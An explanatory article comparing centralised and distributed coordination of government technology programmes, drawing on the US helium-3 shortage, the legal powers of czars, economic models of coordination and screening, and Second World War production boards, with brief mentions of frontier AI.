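# One director or many departments: how governments coordinate technology build-ups, from war production to frontier AI

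## What does it mean to put a technology programme under one director?

Governments sometimes want a technology, such as a bomb, a vaccine or a network of radiation detectors, sooner than markets and ordinary budgets would supply it. The work nearly always falls to several departments, and a government can coordinate them in two broad ways. Under centralised coordination, one appointed person or office can settle disputes between departments and direct the programme's main resources. Under distributed coordination, departments keep their own budgets, staff and decisions, and align them through committees, agreements or a shared plan. The United States has tried both, and many mixtures of the two, from the war production of the 1940s to its current work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

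A director is someone the government appoints to run such a programme across departments, with at least some power to give orders or allocate resources. The title says little about how much power the person has, since one director may sign contracts and hire thousands of people while another has a small office, a few assistants and direct influence with the president.

Technology programmes cross departmental lines because each department has a standing mission, such as defence, energy or health, while a new technology needs money, materials, factories, permits and users that rarely all fall under one mission. Joint arrangements between agencies have multiplied as a result. The US Congressional Research Service's *Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities* attributes the growth partly to the complexity of cross-cutting programmes and partly to crises that exposed the limits of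 existing structures.

### One gas, five departments

Helium-3 is a rare gas that absorbs neutrons well, which makes it useful for detecting nuclear material. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government began installing helium-3 detectors at ports and border crossings, and demand for the gas nearly tripled. *Managing Critical Isotopes* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reconstructs what happened next.

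The Department of Homeland Security had installed more than 1,400 detectors that used helium-3. Defense and Energy also ran detector programmes, and Energy wanted the gas for a large physics facility as well. Health researchers used it to image lungs, and the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, oil companies and road builders needed it too. Nearly all the American supply came from the decay of tritium in the nuclear weapons stockpile. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the weapons, extracted the gas, and a separate office in the same department, the Isotope Program, sold it at auction.

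Neither office thought it was responsible for the overall supply. Between 2003 and 2009 they sold or transferred almost 30,000 litres of the gas a year, while the tritium stockpile produced 8,000 to 10,000. The weapons officials generally treated the amount of gas in stock as classified, because an outsider might use it to work out how much tritium there was, and the sellers assumed they had no need to know the figure. The sellers forecast demand by logging telephone enquiries. In 2008 they recorded nine, for a total of 1,226 litres, while Linde, which purified the gas, estimated that year's demand at nearly 60,000.

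In June 2008 a contractor told the Department of Homeland Security that it could not get enough helium-3 to build the detectors it had promised. Two months later the weapons officials transferred more than 34,000 litres to the physics facility and told the sellers afterwards. In September the two offices renewed their sales agreement for another five years without discussing how much helium-3 was left.

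The White House's National Security Staff set up an interagency committee in July 2009, thirteen months after the contractor's warning. According to Power Magazine, the government then faced projected demand of 76,330 litres of helium-3 for 2010, against 47,600 in stock and about 8,000 a year of new production. The committee gave first priority to uses with no substitute, second to detectors at foreign ports, and third to projects on which large sums had already been spent. It stopped supplying domestic detectors because it judged that other materials would work in them. Projected demand for 2010 fell to 14,557 litres.

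A committee with real power over a single item was able to ration it without a director. For years, though, nobody in the departments had been responsible for spotting the shortage in advance, and GAO blamed the late response on that.

### Six powers

The director of a large technology programme may hold up to six powers: control over money, priority for supplies, contracts, staff and information, and the final say in disputes. Most directors hold only some of them.

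Directors can have different degrees of control over money. The director of national drug control policy, often called the drug czar, assesses whether the agencies' drug budgets are adequate and can make some transfers between them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014). The agencies still spend their own appropriations. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry for national defence, has its own fund. The Secretary of Defense manages it, which makes him dual-hatted, meaning that he holds two official posts at once. But the fund manager does not necessarily decide how the government uses the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

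Money doesn't help a programme much if other customers have already bought the parts it needs. The same Act therefore allows the president to issue priority ratings, which make companies accept certain government contracts and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The president has delegated many of the Act's main powers to the heads of agencies by executive order, so a programme director who heads no agency has to ask one of them for help. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would allow priority ratings only in declared emergencies and disasters. It would also move responsibility for coordinating them from the president to the executive director of an interagency committee.

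Whoever signs the contracts chooses the supplier, sets the terms and can threaten to cancel. A director without that power has to persuade an official who has it. In the helium-3 case, the Isotope Program still held the contract with Linde after the committee took over rationing.

A director controls staff through line authority, the legal power to give orders to people and commit money, as opposed to advising or convening. Franklin Roosevelt's 1939 executive order gave the first White House assistants "no authority over anyone in any department or agency" and barred them from coming between him and his department heads. The drug policy director can hire and pay the staff of his or her own office, but the police and health workers who carry out drug policy answer to others.

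Access to information is easy to overlook, since colleagues in one government might be expected to share it. The sellers of helium-3 did not know how much of it was in stock. The same problem later arose with lithium-6, a possible substitute for helium-3 in detectors. When an Isotope Program official asked weapons officials how much lithium-6 they had, the weapons officials replied that the figure was classified but there was plenty. A more senior manager later told GAO that the program could get the figure through another office.

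The remaining power is the final say when departments disagree about who gets a scarce part or which design to back. A director without it has to take the dispute to the president or wait for the departments to agree. The helium-3 committee could refuse a request outright, and the customer had to wait until the next year to ask again.

### Five designs

Governments bundle these powers in a few common ways. An interagency committee brings departments together to share information and agree on a plan. Its members still answer to their own departments, so it usually works by consent. The helium-3 committee was unusually strong.

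A lead agency is the department with chief responsibility for a task that several departments share. It contributes its own budget and staff but cannot give orders to the other departments. GAO's remedy for helium-3 was similar. It asked the Energy Department to clarify whether the Isotope Program or another office was responsible for each such isotope.

A czar is an official who coordinates a subject across agencies, often without control of their money or staff. The word is journalists' shorthand, and they apply it loosely. *Presidential Advice and Senate Consent* (Relyea, 2009) traced the first American policy czars to the Second World War. In September 1942 the cartoonist Clifford Berryman drew the czars of prices, production and ships squeezed onto one throne, wondering where a fourth would sit. At an October 2009 hearing on czars held by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and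 Governmental Affairs, a witness testified that White House czars hold no departmental office, are appointed by the president alone and answer only to him.

People disagree about whether such posts help. One scholar in the Congressional Research Service's survey held that czars generally fail and blur the lines of authority, because the officials who remain legally responsible lose standing to someone who is not. John Podesta, who ran Barack Obama's transition team, argued that when a problem involves many agencies, somebody in the White House has to keep them to one strategy. Both could be right about different czars, depending on the powers each one had.

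A programme office is a unit that a government sets up to deliver one technology, with its own budget, staff and contracts. It buys most of what it needs from companies. A single project that owns its plant also runs laboratories and factories itself. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

The table shows the normal pattern. Exceptions are common, and a determined president can give any of these bodies more influence than it has on paper.

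| Design | Money | Priority over supplies | Contracts | Staff | Information | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency committee | No | Rarely, for one item | No | On loan from members | What members choose to share | By consent |
| Lead agency | Its own budget | If the president delegates it | Its own | Its own | Its own, and what others share | Over its own part |
| Czar | Seldom; may review budgets | Seldom | Seldom | A small office | Often, with the president's backing | Seldom; can appeal to the president |
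| Programme office | Yes | Sometimes, through its parent department | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside the programme | Inside the programme |
| Single project with its own plant | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes, and can restrict it | On nearly everything, below the president |

Central power generally increases down the table, but unevenly. A czar has a wider reach than a lead agency but far fewer resources, so the lead agency may well win a dispute over money.

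### Deciding and doing

People call a programme "centralised" when one body sets the priorities and settles the conflicts, or when one body does the work with its own staff in its own buildings. A programme can centralise decisions without centralising the work, as in the rationing of helium-3.

After 2009, a laboratory that needed gas sent its request to a "champion", an official who spoke for that group of users and checked the request against the rationing policy. The champion passed it to the committee, which weighed it against the priorities and the amount available but did not extract, store or deliver gas itself. If the committee agreed, the laboratory ordered the gas from Linde, which confirmed the allocation with the champion before shipping it.

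Earlier, the arrangement had been the opposite. Very few organisations did much of the work, but nobody was deciding how fast to use up the stock of helium-3. Linde ran the only commercial plant in the country licensed to remove traces of tritium from the gas, and a single office handled the auctions.

Whether a government centralises decisions or the work itself affects what a programme's success can show. Suppose a government puts one person in charge of priorities and pays several rival companies to build the product. Success would support having one person set priorities, but not having one organisation do the building. Committees and czars centralise only decisions, if they centralise anything. A programme office makes the decisions and hires others to do most of the work. Only a single project with its own plant centralises both, and even then the share of the work done by outside firms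 needs checking.

### Statute, order, announcement

In the United States, the way a director's post is created limits the powers it can carry. The Congressional Research Service reads the Constitution as allowing only Congress to create a federal office. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law must be an officer. Officers need Senate confirmation, unless Congress lets the president, a court or a department head appoint a lesser officer alone. Justice Department lawyers have since described an office as a continuing post that carries some of the government's power to bind other people. So a president who wants a director quickly can appoint an adviser, but the adviser cannot lawfully bind companies or departments in his or her own name.

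Congress created the post of drug policy director by statute, with cabinet rank and Senate confirmation. The director has duties that a new president cannot simply drop, including telling agencies and Congress when an agency's policy departs from the national strategy. Much of the job is still coordination and evaluation. Congress can give a director the power to command agencies, but it has to include that power in the statute.

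Obama created the Director of Urban Affairs by executive order to coordinate policy on cities. The order did not change any department's legal authority or the budget office's control of budget proposals. The director could still have great influence without legal authority, because officials would assume that he spoke for the president.

The "pay czar" of the 2008 financial crisis came about in a third way. Congress had authorised the Treasury secretary to issue regulations for the bank rescue, and the secretary used one to create a Special Master, who ruled on executive pay at rescued companies. The regulation made his final determinations binding. The rescue programme's inspector general questioned whether anyone so independent could serve without Senate confirmation. The Justice Department's lawyers thought he could, because his remit was narrow, the secretary could dismiss him at will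 and, on the Treasury's reading, the secretary could also review his decisions. On executive pay, this mid-level appointee had more binding power than the drug policy director with cabinet rank had on drug policy, because a statute authorised the regulation that created his post.

An announcement is the quickest way to put a programme under one director, but it gives the director no legal power by itself. Any authority has to come from a post the director already holds, a later order, or the departments' belief that the president means it. Donald Trump used a social media post to announce the Super Intelligence Force, his AI task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Financial Express article *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

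The instrument also affects how long a director lasts. A later president can quickly revoke an executive order, and Congress can cut off the director's salary. Its spending law for 2014 barred pay for four Obama posts, including the White House directors of health reform and urban affairs. Obama's budget office had objected to a similar ban, arguing that a president may take advice from whomever he likes. Statutory powers are harder to remove, though Congress can give them an end date. Most of those in the Defense Production Act were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, until Congress extended them in a stopgap spending law, covered in *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (The Trucker, 2026).

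## In theory, when does central coordination beat distributed coordination?

After the September 2001 attacks, Americans argued over whether their intelligence agencies needed a single director. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), a summary of an economics paper of the same name, quotes both sides. The politician Jim Ramstad wanted a director because the agencies needed to coordinate their operations better and exchange more information. Joe Galloway, a military consultant to a newspaper chain, thought some competition and independence were good for intelligence.

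Economic models help show when central or distributed coordination works better. The three below cover making separate decisions fit together, approving or rejecting proposals, and choosing how many approaches to try at once. The best arrangement for one of these jobs can be a bad one for another.

### Making decisions fit together

The paper behind that summary is by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*. They had companies in mind, but the set-up suits government departments too. Suppose two departments are ordering radios. Each wants a model that suits its own work, and both lose if their staff cannot talk to each other. A number θ (theta) stands for the radio that would suit a department best, and d for the one it gets. The first department's loss is

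(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

and the second department's loss has the same form. The first term is the cost of a radio that suits the department badly, and the second is the cost of two radios that don't match. The number δ (delta) is the importance of matching relative to local fit.

Suppose θ₁ = −1, θ₂ = 1 and δ = 1. If each department buys its favourite radio, the radios are 2 apart and each department loses 4, for a total loss of 8.

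A centre that knows what both departments need and wants the lowest total loss chooses −0.2 and 0.2. Each department then loses 0.64 through poor local fit and 0.16 through mismatch, so the two departments together lose 1.60.

Now suppose the departments decide for themselves, each knowing the other's needs but caring only about its own loss. They still move towards each other, because a mismatch adds to each one's loss, but neither counts the harm it does to the other. They settle at −⅓ and ⅓, for a total loss of 1.78.

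If the centre knows neither department's needs, its best choice is 0 for both. The radios then match perfectly but suit neither department, and the total loss is 2.00. So the centre beats the departments if it knows enough about them, and most of what it knows comes from the departments.

Alonso and his co-authors therefore asked what self-interested managers would tell a centre and what they would tell each other. They assumed that a manager can report anything without penalty, that nobody can check the report, and that whoever decides cannot promise in advance how to use it. Each manager gives weight λ (lambda) to his own unit's results and 1 − λ to the other's. At λ = ½ he is impartial, and at λ = 1, as in the radio example, he is completely selfish.

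A selfish manager expects the centre to impose a compromise, so he exaggerates how unusual his needs are. With δ = 1, he would like the centre to believe they are 1.5 times as extreme as they are. The centre knows this and discounts what he says, so he can credibly convey only a rough range, which gets wider as his needs get more extreme. He has a stronger motive to exaggerate to the other manager, because he hopes to move that manager's decision towards his own. He would like the other manager to believe his needs are three times as extreme as they are. Biased managers therefore always reveal more to an impartial centre than to each other.

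That advantage shrinks as matching becomes more important. The centre pays less attention to local needs, so the managers exaggerate more. Managers who decide for themselves become more willing to listen to each other, because a mismatch would cost them a lot, and so they have less reason to exaggerate. The paper's formulas give these figures for completely selfish managers:

| Importance of matching (δ) | Uncertainty left after reports to the centre | Uncertainty left after reports to each other | Average loss if the centre decides | Average loss if the units decide |
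|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 23% | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 14% | 15% | 0.558 | 0.572 |

The losses are averages over all the needs the units might have, scaled by how much those needs vary. When matching hardly matters, even selfish units do better deciding for themselves, because they know their own needs exactly. At δ = 1, central control does clearly better. As δ rises without limit, the two arrangements lead to the same decisions, so the gap in losses closes.

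The paper's best-known result is that when managers are only mildly biased, with λ below 17/28 (about 0.61), the units do better than the centre however important matching is. The centre does better only when the managers are fairly selfish and matching matters a good deal. But the margin can be very small. With λ = 0.6 and δ = 1, the average loss is 0.420 for the units and 0.421 for the centre. A government whose departments were that public-spirited would have little reason to centralise or decentralise them.

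Companies can make their managers less selfish. Until 1918 General Motors paid its division managers a share of their own division's profits. It later set up committees where the divisions' engineers could swap ideas, and a bonus plan that also rewarded contributions to the whole company. Alfred Sloan, its longtime head, thought the bonus plan mattered almost as much as the committees. Governments would find this harder to copy, since officials' budgets and promotions usually come from their own department. That suggests a high λ, and a stronger case for central coordination where departments' work has to fit together closely.

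The case for a centre is also stronger when one unit decides first, because that unit suits itself, knowing that the other will have to adjust. Alonso and colleagues found that, in this case, the centre does better at any level of bias once matching is important enough. But for any given importance of matching, the units still do better on their own if their bias is small enough.

The assumption of cheap talk may make the centre look weaker than it is in practice. If someone can check the claims, as the "champions" did for helium-3, the centre's result moves towards the 1.60 of the radio example. On the other hand, the model favours the centre by assuming it always has time to read the reports. When the paper appeared, it reported no known statistical study of the predictions and offered the histories of General Motors and BP as informal support.

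### Approving and rejecting

Many decisions in a technology programme are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fund a proposal, approve a design or let a product out of the laboratory. The people who decide sometimes approve things they should reject and reject things they should approve. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of combining their judgements. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if one screener approves it and a second, higher screener does too. In what they called a polyarchy, each screener can approve a proposal alone, so an applicant rejected by one office can try the next.

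If a screener passes a proposal with probability p, and the two judge independently, the chances of approval are

both must approve: p²

either may approve: 1 − (1 − p)²

Suppose two screeners judge projects independently, and each approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Requiring both approvals lets through 64% of the good projects and 9% of the bad. Requiring only one lets through 96% of the good and 51% of the bad.

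The table compares the rules on 50 good proposals and 50 bad ones, assuming each good project brings a benefit of 10. It shows the net benefit, before paying the screeners, for different losses from a wrong approval. It includes a single screener and a committee of three that decides by majority.

| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Net benefit if a bad one costs 2 | If it costs 10 | If it costs 50 |
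|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 32 | 4.5 | 311 | 275 | 95 |
| One screener | 40 | 15 | 370 | 250 | −350 |
| Either of two | 48 | 25.5 | 429 | 225 | −795 |
| Majority of three | 44.8 | 10.8 | 426 | 340 | −92 |

Requiring approval from both screeners, instead of either one, blocks 16 more good projects and 21 more bad ones. That is worthwhile if the loss from a bad project is more than 16/21, or about three-quarters, of the gain from a good one. This threshold depends on the mix of proposals, and falls to about a twelfth if only one in ten is good.

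Requiring two approvals therefore suits decisions where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, such as licensing a drug or releasing a frontier model that could help someone build a weapon. In early research, a bad grant usually wastes little more than its own money, while a good project that goes unfunded may have been worth many times its grant, so it makes sense to have several offices that can each approve a grant on their own.

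The strict rule, or "hierarchy", does not need a single director, because its benefit comes from the second opinion. Two separate departments that each hold a veto produce the same figures as a department with a director above it. If a director replaces the departments' judgement with his or her own, the programme has only one screener, which is a poor arrangement when mistakes are expensive.

The second opinion has to be independent. A director who reads only the department's summary will tend to repeat its errors. If both screeners make exactly the same mistakes, either rule passes 0.8 of the good projects and 0.3 of the bad, just as one screener would. Extra screening also takes time and money, which the table ignores. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weighed the gains from more evaluation against its cost, and worked out the best size for a committee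 and how much agreement it should require.

The screeners here are all equally good, but a single director may be bad at the job. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how organisations choose their managers over time. They found that the quality of managers varies more in a more centralised system, partly because a very capable person at the top has a large effect on who else gets appointed. A government that relies on one director therefore gambles more on one appointment. It might accept that gamble in an emergency, when average performance would not be enough.

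### Trying several approaches at once

When nobody knows which technical approach will work, a government can fund several at once, a strategy called parallel paths. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied this strategy for the US Air Force at RAND, a research institute. He concluded that it makes most sense when the advance sought is large, when it is unclear which design is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

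The simplest version of the arithmetic gives every path the same chance of success, p, and makes them succeed or fail independently. With N paths, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Five independent paths, each with a 0.3 chance of success, give a 0.83 chance that at least one succeeds. If success is worth 100, a second success adds nothing, and each path costs 5, the first path adds 30 to the expected benefit. Each later path matters only if all the earlier ones fail, so it adds 0.7 times as much as the one before it. The sixth adds 5.04, which just covers its cost, but the seventh adds only 3.53.

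Nelson's own example, published in 1961, was a fighter aircraft, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes back over its figures. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that it shows the design to be easy, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the whole project takes an average of $90 million and 58 months. With two, the averages fall to $88 million and 50.8 months, because the better chance of finding an easy design saves more than the extra prototype costs. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best.

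Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option of trying designs one at a time. The Air Force could build one prototype, stop if the design was easy, and otherwise start on another, up to a limit of three. That would cost only $80.4 million on average, but take 65.7 months. On these figures, building two prototypes at once becomes the better choice when a month's delay costs more than about half a million dollars. The case for parallel paths therefore depends heavily on urgency. It is also weaker if engineers learn something from each finished test that helps with the next one, and stronger if teams working at the same time can learn from each other.

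This assumes that the paths fail independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on one assumption, perhaps about how a material behaves, which has an even chance of being wrong. Every path fails if the assumption is wrong, and each has a 0.6 chance of success if it is right. A single path still has a 0.3 chance overall, but the chance that at least one of five succeeds falls from 0.83 to 0.49. The second path adds 12 to the expected benefit and the third adds 4.80, which is less than its cost, so the best number of paths drops from six to two. If the paths always succeed or fail together, only one is worth funding.

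One agency can pay for all the parallel paths, or several organisations can each pursue their own. A single funder has an advantage when the benefits are shared. Suppose that two departments would each get half of the prize of 100, whichever of them paid for the successful path. Each additional path is worth half as much to the department that pays for it as to the two departments together. The fourth path is worth 5.15 to that department, which is more than it costs, but the fifth is worth 3.60, which is less. The departments therefore stop at four paths and have a 0.76 chance of success. A single funder who counted the whole prize would pay for six and have a 0.88 chance.

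A single funder risks backing paths that are too alike. Scherer gives the example of an organisation that runs several trials but favours certain broad technical approaches, so the results are no longer independent. Separate departments can make the same mistake if their experts all trained in the same place, but no single person's preferences decide what all of them try. One budget divided among teams that are free to disagree may be a good compromise. The Manhattan Project did something like this when it funded rival methods of making bomb material under a single command.

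### Politics, secrecy and changing goals

These models assume that the director wants the programme as a whole to succeed. Real directors have other aims too. They may favour the department they came from, or want something to announce before an election. Alonso and colleagues say their results hold in much the same form if the centre favours one unit, provided it cares only about how the units do. A director who cares about an election date does not meet that condition, and department heads who know this will tailor their reports accordingly.

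Secrecy can stop the reports altogether, as it did with the size of the helium-3 stock. In the radio example, by contrast, managers can always report something, even if they exaggerate. Secrecy can also make a second opinion useless if the second screener has no clearance to see the evidence. If secrecy keeps teams on parallel paths from talking to each other, they are less likely to copy a bad idea, but they may also spend months repeating a failure that another team has already had.

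All three models also hold fixed the goal and the value of reaching it. In a programme that lasts for years, a war may end, a rival may get there first, or the users may discover that they want something else. One person who controls the money can redirect it quickly, but if that person picks the wrong goal, the whole programme goes wrong at once, as the parallel paths do when they share a false assumption. Departments with their own budgets would be slower to follow a good change of direction, but some would probably still be working on the old goal if it turned out to be the right one.

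## How did wartime production come under a single director?

The main precedents came from the First World War. After a shortage of shells in the spring of 1915, Britain moved munitions supply from the War Office to a new Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George. The ministry placed contracts, built factories and regulated private ones. The American equivalent, the War Industries Board, began work in July 1917 and later came under the financier Bernard Baruch. According to a U.S. Army history, the board coordinated the Army's and Navy's purchasing and decided whose orders came first. Food and fuel had separate administrators.

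In the Second World War, the United States went through four arrangements before it put one director over the whole home front. The main official account is the Bureau of the Budget's *The United States at War* (1946). The Bureau had drafted many of Roosevelt's orders on organisation and had argued against giving some czars wide powers, so it was partly judging its own work.

### From seven advisers to one chairman

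Roosevelt appointed the National Defense Advisory Commission in May 1940. Each of its seven advisers covered one field, such as raw materials, employment or prices. According to the Bureau's chapter *Laying Administrative Foundations*, Roosevelt meant them to draw up plans, but they were soon approving military contracts and reviewing applications for tax relief on new defence plants. Nobody was in charge of all seven, and critics called for a single head.

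William Knudsen, the adviser on industrial production and a former president of General Motors, proposed a Director of Industrial Mobilization with power over almost the whole home front. Roosevelt refused. He told reporters that no single "Czar", "Poobah" or "Akhoond of Swat" had all the qualities for the job. According to the Bureau, people would have seen any director as the agent of either business or labour, and the president needed both to support aid to Britain.

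In January 1941 Roosevelt replaced much of the commission with the Office of Production Management, which had two heads, Knudsen and the union leader Sidney Hillman. When a reporter asked why there was no single head, Roosevelt replied, "I have a single, responsible head; his name is Knudsen and Hillman." The two men worked together better than the critics expected, and their lack of power was a bigger problem than their shared leadership. They could issue priority ratings, but the War and Navy Departments still signed their own contracts and decided how many tanks and ships they needed. Nobody was looking after civilian supply, so in April Roosevelt created a second office to share out whatever the military left. It had to ask the Office of Production Management to enforce its decisions.

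On 28 August 1941, Roosevelt added a Supply Priorities and Allocations Board on top of the existing agencies, as the Bureau records in *Rounding Out Defense Organization*. The new board could divide materials between the military, civilians and friendly countries. Its members included the secretaries of War and the Navy, the price administrator, Knudsen and Hillman, so several of the people allocating materials were also requesting them. The order creating the board did not specify how it should deal with the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the government lender that paid for many of the new war plants.

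After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt merged the board and the office into a War Production Board, this time giving the powers to one man. Donald Nelson, a former Sears, Roebuck executive, became chairman in January 1942, and the other members could only advise him. On paper, he had general authority over war procurement and production and could set the policies of every department that took part.

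Nelson used much less power than that. He left contracts with the armed services and let them issue many of the priority ratings. His staff could point out that the Army had ordered too many spare parts for its tanks, but they did not know the strategic plans, so they could not judge whether it needed the tanks. In *Coordinating the War Agencies*, the Bureau argued that a chairman who decided what each service received would in effect have been commander in chief. In the summer of 1942 the Army and Navy Munitions Board nearly won a veto over his main decisions.

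### When every order is urgent

The War Production Board also inherited a system of priority ratings that was breaking down. The graded ratings worked well while few orders were urgent. But each procurement officer was responsible for his own orders, whether tanks or boots, and lost nothing by using a high rating. As top ratings became common, officials added higher grades, which soon became common as well.

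If a factory could make 100 electric motors a month and had orders for 150, all rated AA-1, the ratings didn't help it choose which to fill first. According to the Bureau's *Full Tide of War*, the rules made it fill the orders by date of arrival, so the Navy might receive electrical equipment for ships it would not launch for another year while an urgent Army order waited. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly because materials had run out.

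This is the exaggeration problem from the economic models in the previous section. A new top grade helps only while few programmes, such as the Manhattan Project, can get it.

The board first tried letting separate divisions ration the scarcest materials, but they did not coordinate their decisions, so a contractor could receive copper but no steel. It then tried the Production Requirements Plan, which became compulsory in October 1942 for about 10,000 of the larger war contractors. Each plant reported everything it needed, and the board allotted materials to it directly. The reports exposed large excess stocks. But the plan required officials in Washington to work out allotments for thousands of separate plants, and the Army and some large industrialists thought it unworkable.

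### How much could the country make?

No way of sharing out materials would work if the programmes added up to more than the country could produce. In January 1942 the board's staff added up the services' plans for the year, which came to about $60 billion. They thought the country could produce about $40 billion. Industry eventually produced about 10% more than they estimated, still far less than the services had planned.

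The excess disrupted production. Factories hired workers and ordered machinery for goods they could not finish, which left other factories short of both. Output of easy items ran ahead of schedule while the hard items that went with them fell behind. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

On 6 October 1942 the economist Robert Nathan told the board that the plans for 1943 totalled $115 billion. His Planning Committee judged this impossible, and the Bureau later estimated the excess at about $45 billion. At the meetings that followed, generals and admirals defended their programmes and wanted to cut civilian goods instead. Nelson, with Roosevelt's support, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise the total.

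The services gave way after a fight. In February the Army's supply programme for 1942 was $62 billion. Revisions took it to $45 billion in April, $38 billion in May, $40 billion in September and $31 billion on 12 November, about what the factories delivered that year. The last cut is weak evidence of good forecasting, since only seven weeks of the year were left. But the planners were right that the original programme was too large, and they won the argument without taking over military strategy. They estimated how much was possible and left the Joint Chiefs to decide what to give up.

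### The Controlled Materials Plan

In September 1942 Nelson appointed two new vice chairmen. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had worked for the Army and Navy Munitions Board, took charge of materials. Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, took charge of production schedules.

Eberstadt heard several proposals for replacing the Production Requirements Plan. The services wanted each large user to get a fixed percentage of every scarce material. A group of car-industry engineers wanted to give each main contractor warrants for the materials its contracts required. A committee back from England recommended the British system of steel allocation. Eberstadt brought the groups together behind locked doors, with British advisers who had flown over, and they agreed on a compromise. The board announced it as the Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November 1942. It took partial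 effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July.

The plan controlled steel, copper and aluminium. Every quarter, it allotted physical quantities of each metal to "claimant agencies", each of which represented a group of users. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943) listed fourteen of them, including the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission, the Department of Agriculture and the Office of Rubber Director. Each agency told the board's Requirements Committee what it needed. The committee, chaired by Eberstadt, compared the claims with the expected supply and gave each agency a single allotment of each metal. The agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, and they passed part of their shares to subcontractors.

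An example with invented figures shows how this worked. Suppose the mills can roll 100,000 tons of steel plate in a quarter, and the agencies ask for 140,000. The Maritime Commission wants 42,000 tons for 14 cargo ships, at 3,000 tons each. The committee allots it 30,000 tons, enough for ten ships, so the Commission has to choose which four to postpone. It gives 12,000 tons of its allotment to a shipyard with a contract for four ships. The yard keeps 10,400 tons for the hulls and passes 1,600 to a boilermaker, which keeps 1,500 and passes 100 to a firm that makes valves. All three can now order steel from the mills, for a total of 12,000 tons.

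Under the old system, officials could issue any number of top ratings. Under the new one, they allotted the steel itself, and each ton could be allotted only once. An agency that gave too much to one contractor had less for its others, so it had a reason to question that contractor's claims. The agencies still exaggerated their own needs to the committee, and the board's staff still had to check their figures. The staff could often reduce a request for steel without reducing the number of tanks.

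The plan centralised decisions about how much of each metal each agency received, and left most of the detail to people who knew the contracts. It gave the armed services and their main contractors considerable power over smaller firms. Repairs and most civilian needs did not fit the chain of agencies and contractors, so the board handled them itself.

It didn't solve the shortage of components. A shipyard might have all its steel but no valves, because suppliers still filled orders for valves, motors and bearings by priority rating. In February 1943 the board began to approve and freeze delivery schedules for the scarcest components. That June it also asked contractors on some military programmes to trace each component to the product that needed it. This took so much paperwork that the board simplified the system early in 1944.

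Scheduling also brought Wilson into conflict with Eberstadt. Wilson was responsible for aircraft, and reportedly complained that the aluminium from Eberstadt's side came in the wrong sizes and shapes for aircraft parts. Both men needed the board's industry divisions, most of which reported to Eberstadt. In February 1943 Nelson moved several of them to Wilson, and less than two weeks later he asked Eberstadt to resign. Nelson said materials and production had become one job. His struggle with the military was also a factor, since the military reportedly wanted him removed and Eberstadt was thought to favour the military. Nelson had therefore put production and materials under one deputy three months before Roosevelt appointed a director for the whole home front.

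### Directors for rubber, oil and aircraft

When a single product ran short, politicians and journalists usually called for a czar with full power over it. Rubber came closest to getting one. Japan's advance had cut off more than 90% of American imports of natural rubber. On 1 July 1942 the country had 578,000 long tons in stock and expected to import another 53,000 by January 1944. Military and other essential users would need 842,000 over the same period, even with no new tyres for private cars. Synthetic rubber had to cover the gap of 211,000 tons, but the country had made only 8,383 tons in 1941.

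Congress passed a bill for an independent rubber agency whose orders would have taken precedence over all others. Roosevelt vetoed it because it would have broken up the War Production Board's control of priorities. He asked Baruch and two scientists, James Conant and Karl Compton, to investigate. They found that a quarrel between two agencies had held up new plants for a key ingredient, and that the board's own rubber branch had spent six weeks getting technical data released. They recommended appointing a director with complete authority over rubber manufacture and raising planned capacity from 800,000 to 1,100,000 tons a year.

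William Jeffers, the president of the Union Pacific Railroad, became Rubber Director in September 1942, working within the board and reporting to Nelson. He decided who received rubber and could order other agencies to carry out parts of the rubber programme. Nelson refused to let him allot the steel and components for his own plants, so Jeffers had to compete for them with the aircraft and escort vessel programmes. He pressed so hard that he clashed with the heads of the other programmes.

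| Year | Synthetic rubber made in the US (long tons) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,383 |
| 1942 | 22,434 |
| 1943 | 231,722 |
| 1944 | 753,111 |

Output in 1943 was less than half of the 516,000 tons that officials had forecast before Jeffers arrived, but it covered the 211,000-ton gap, so the programme achieved its main purpose. It is harder to say how much of this was due to Jeffers. The government had already started building plants when he took over, and petrol rationing, which Baruch's committee had recommended mainly to save tyres, also stretched the supply.

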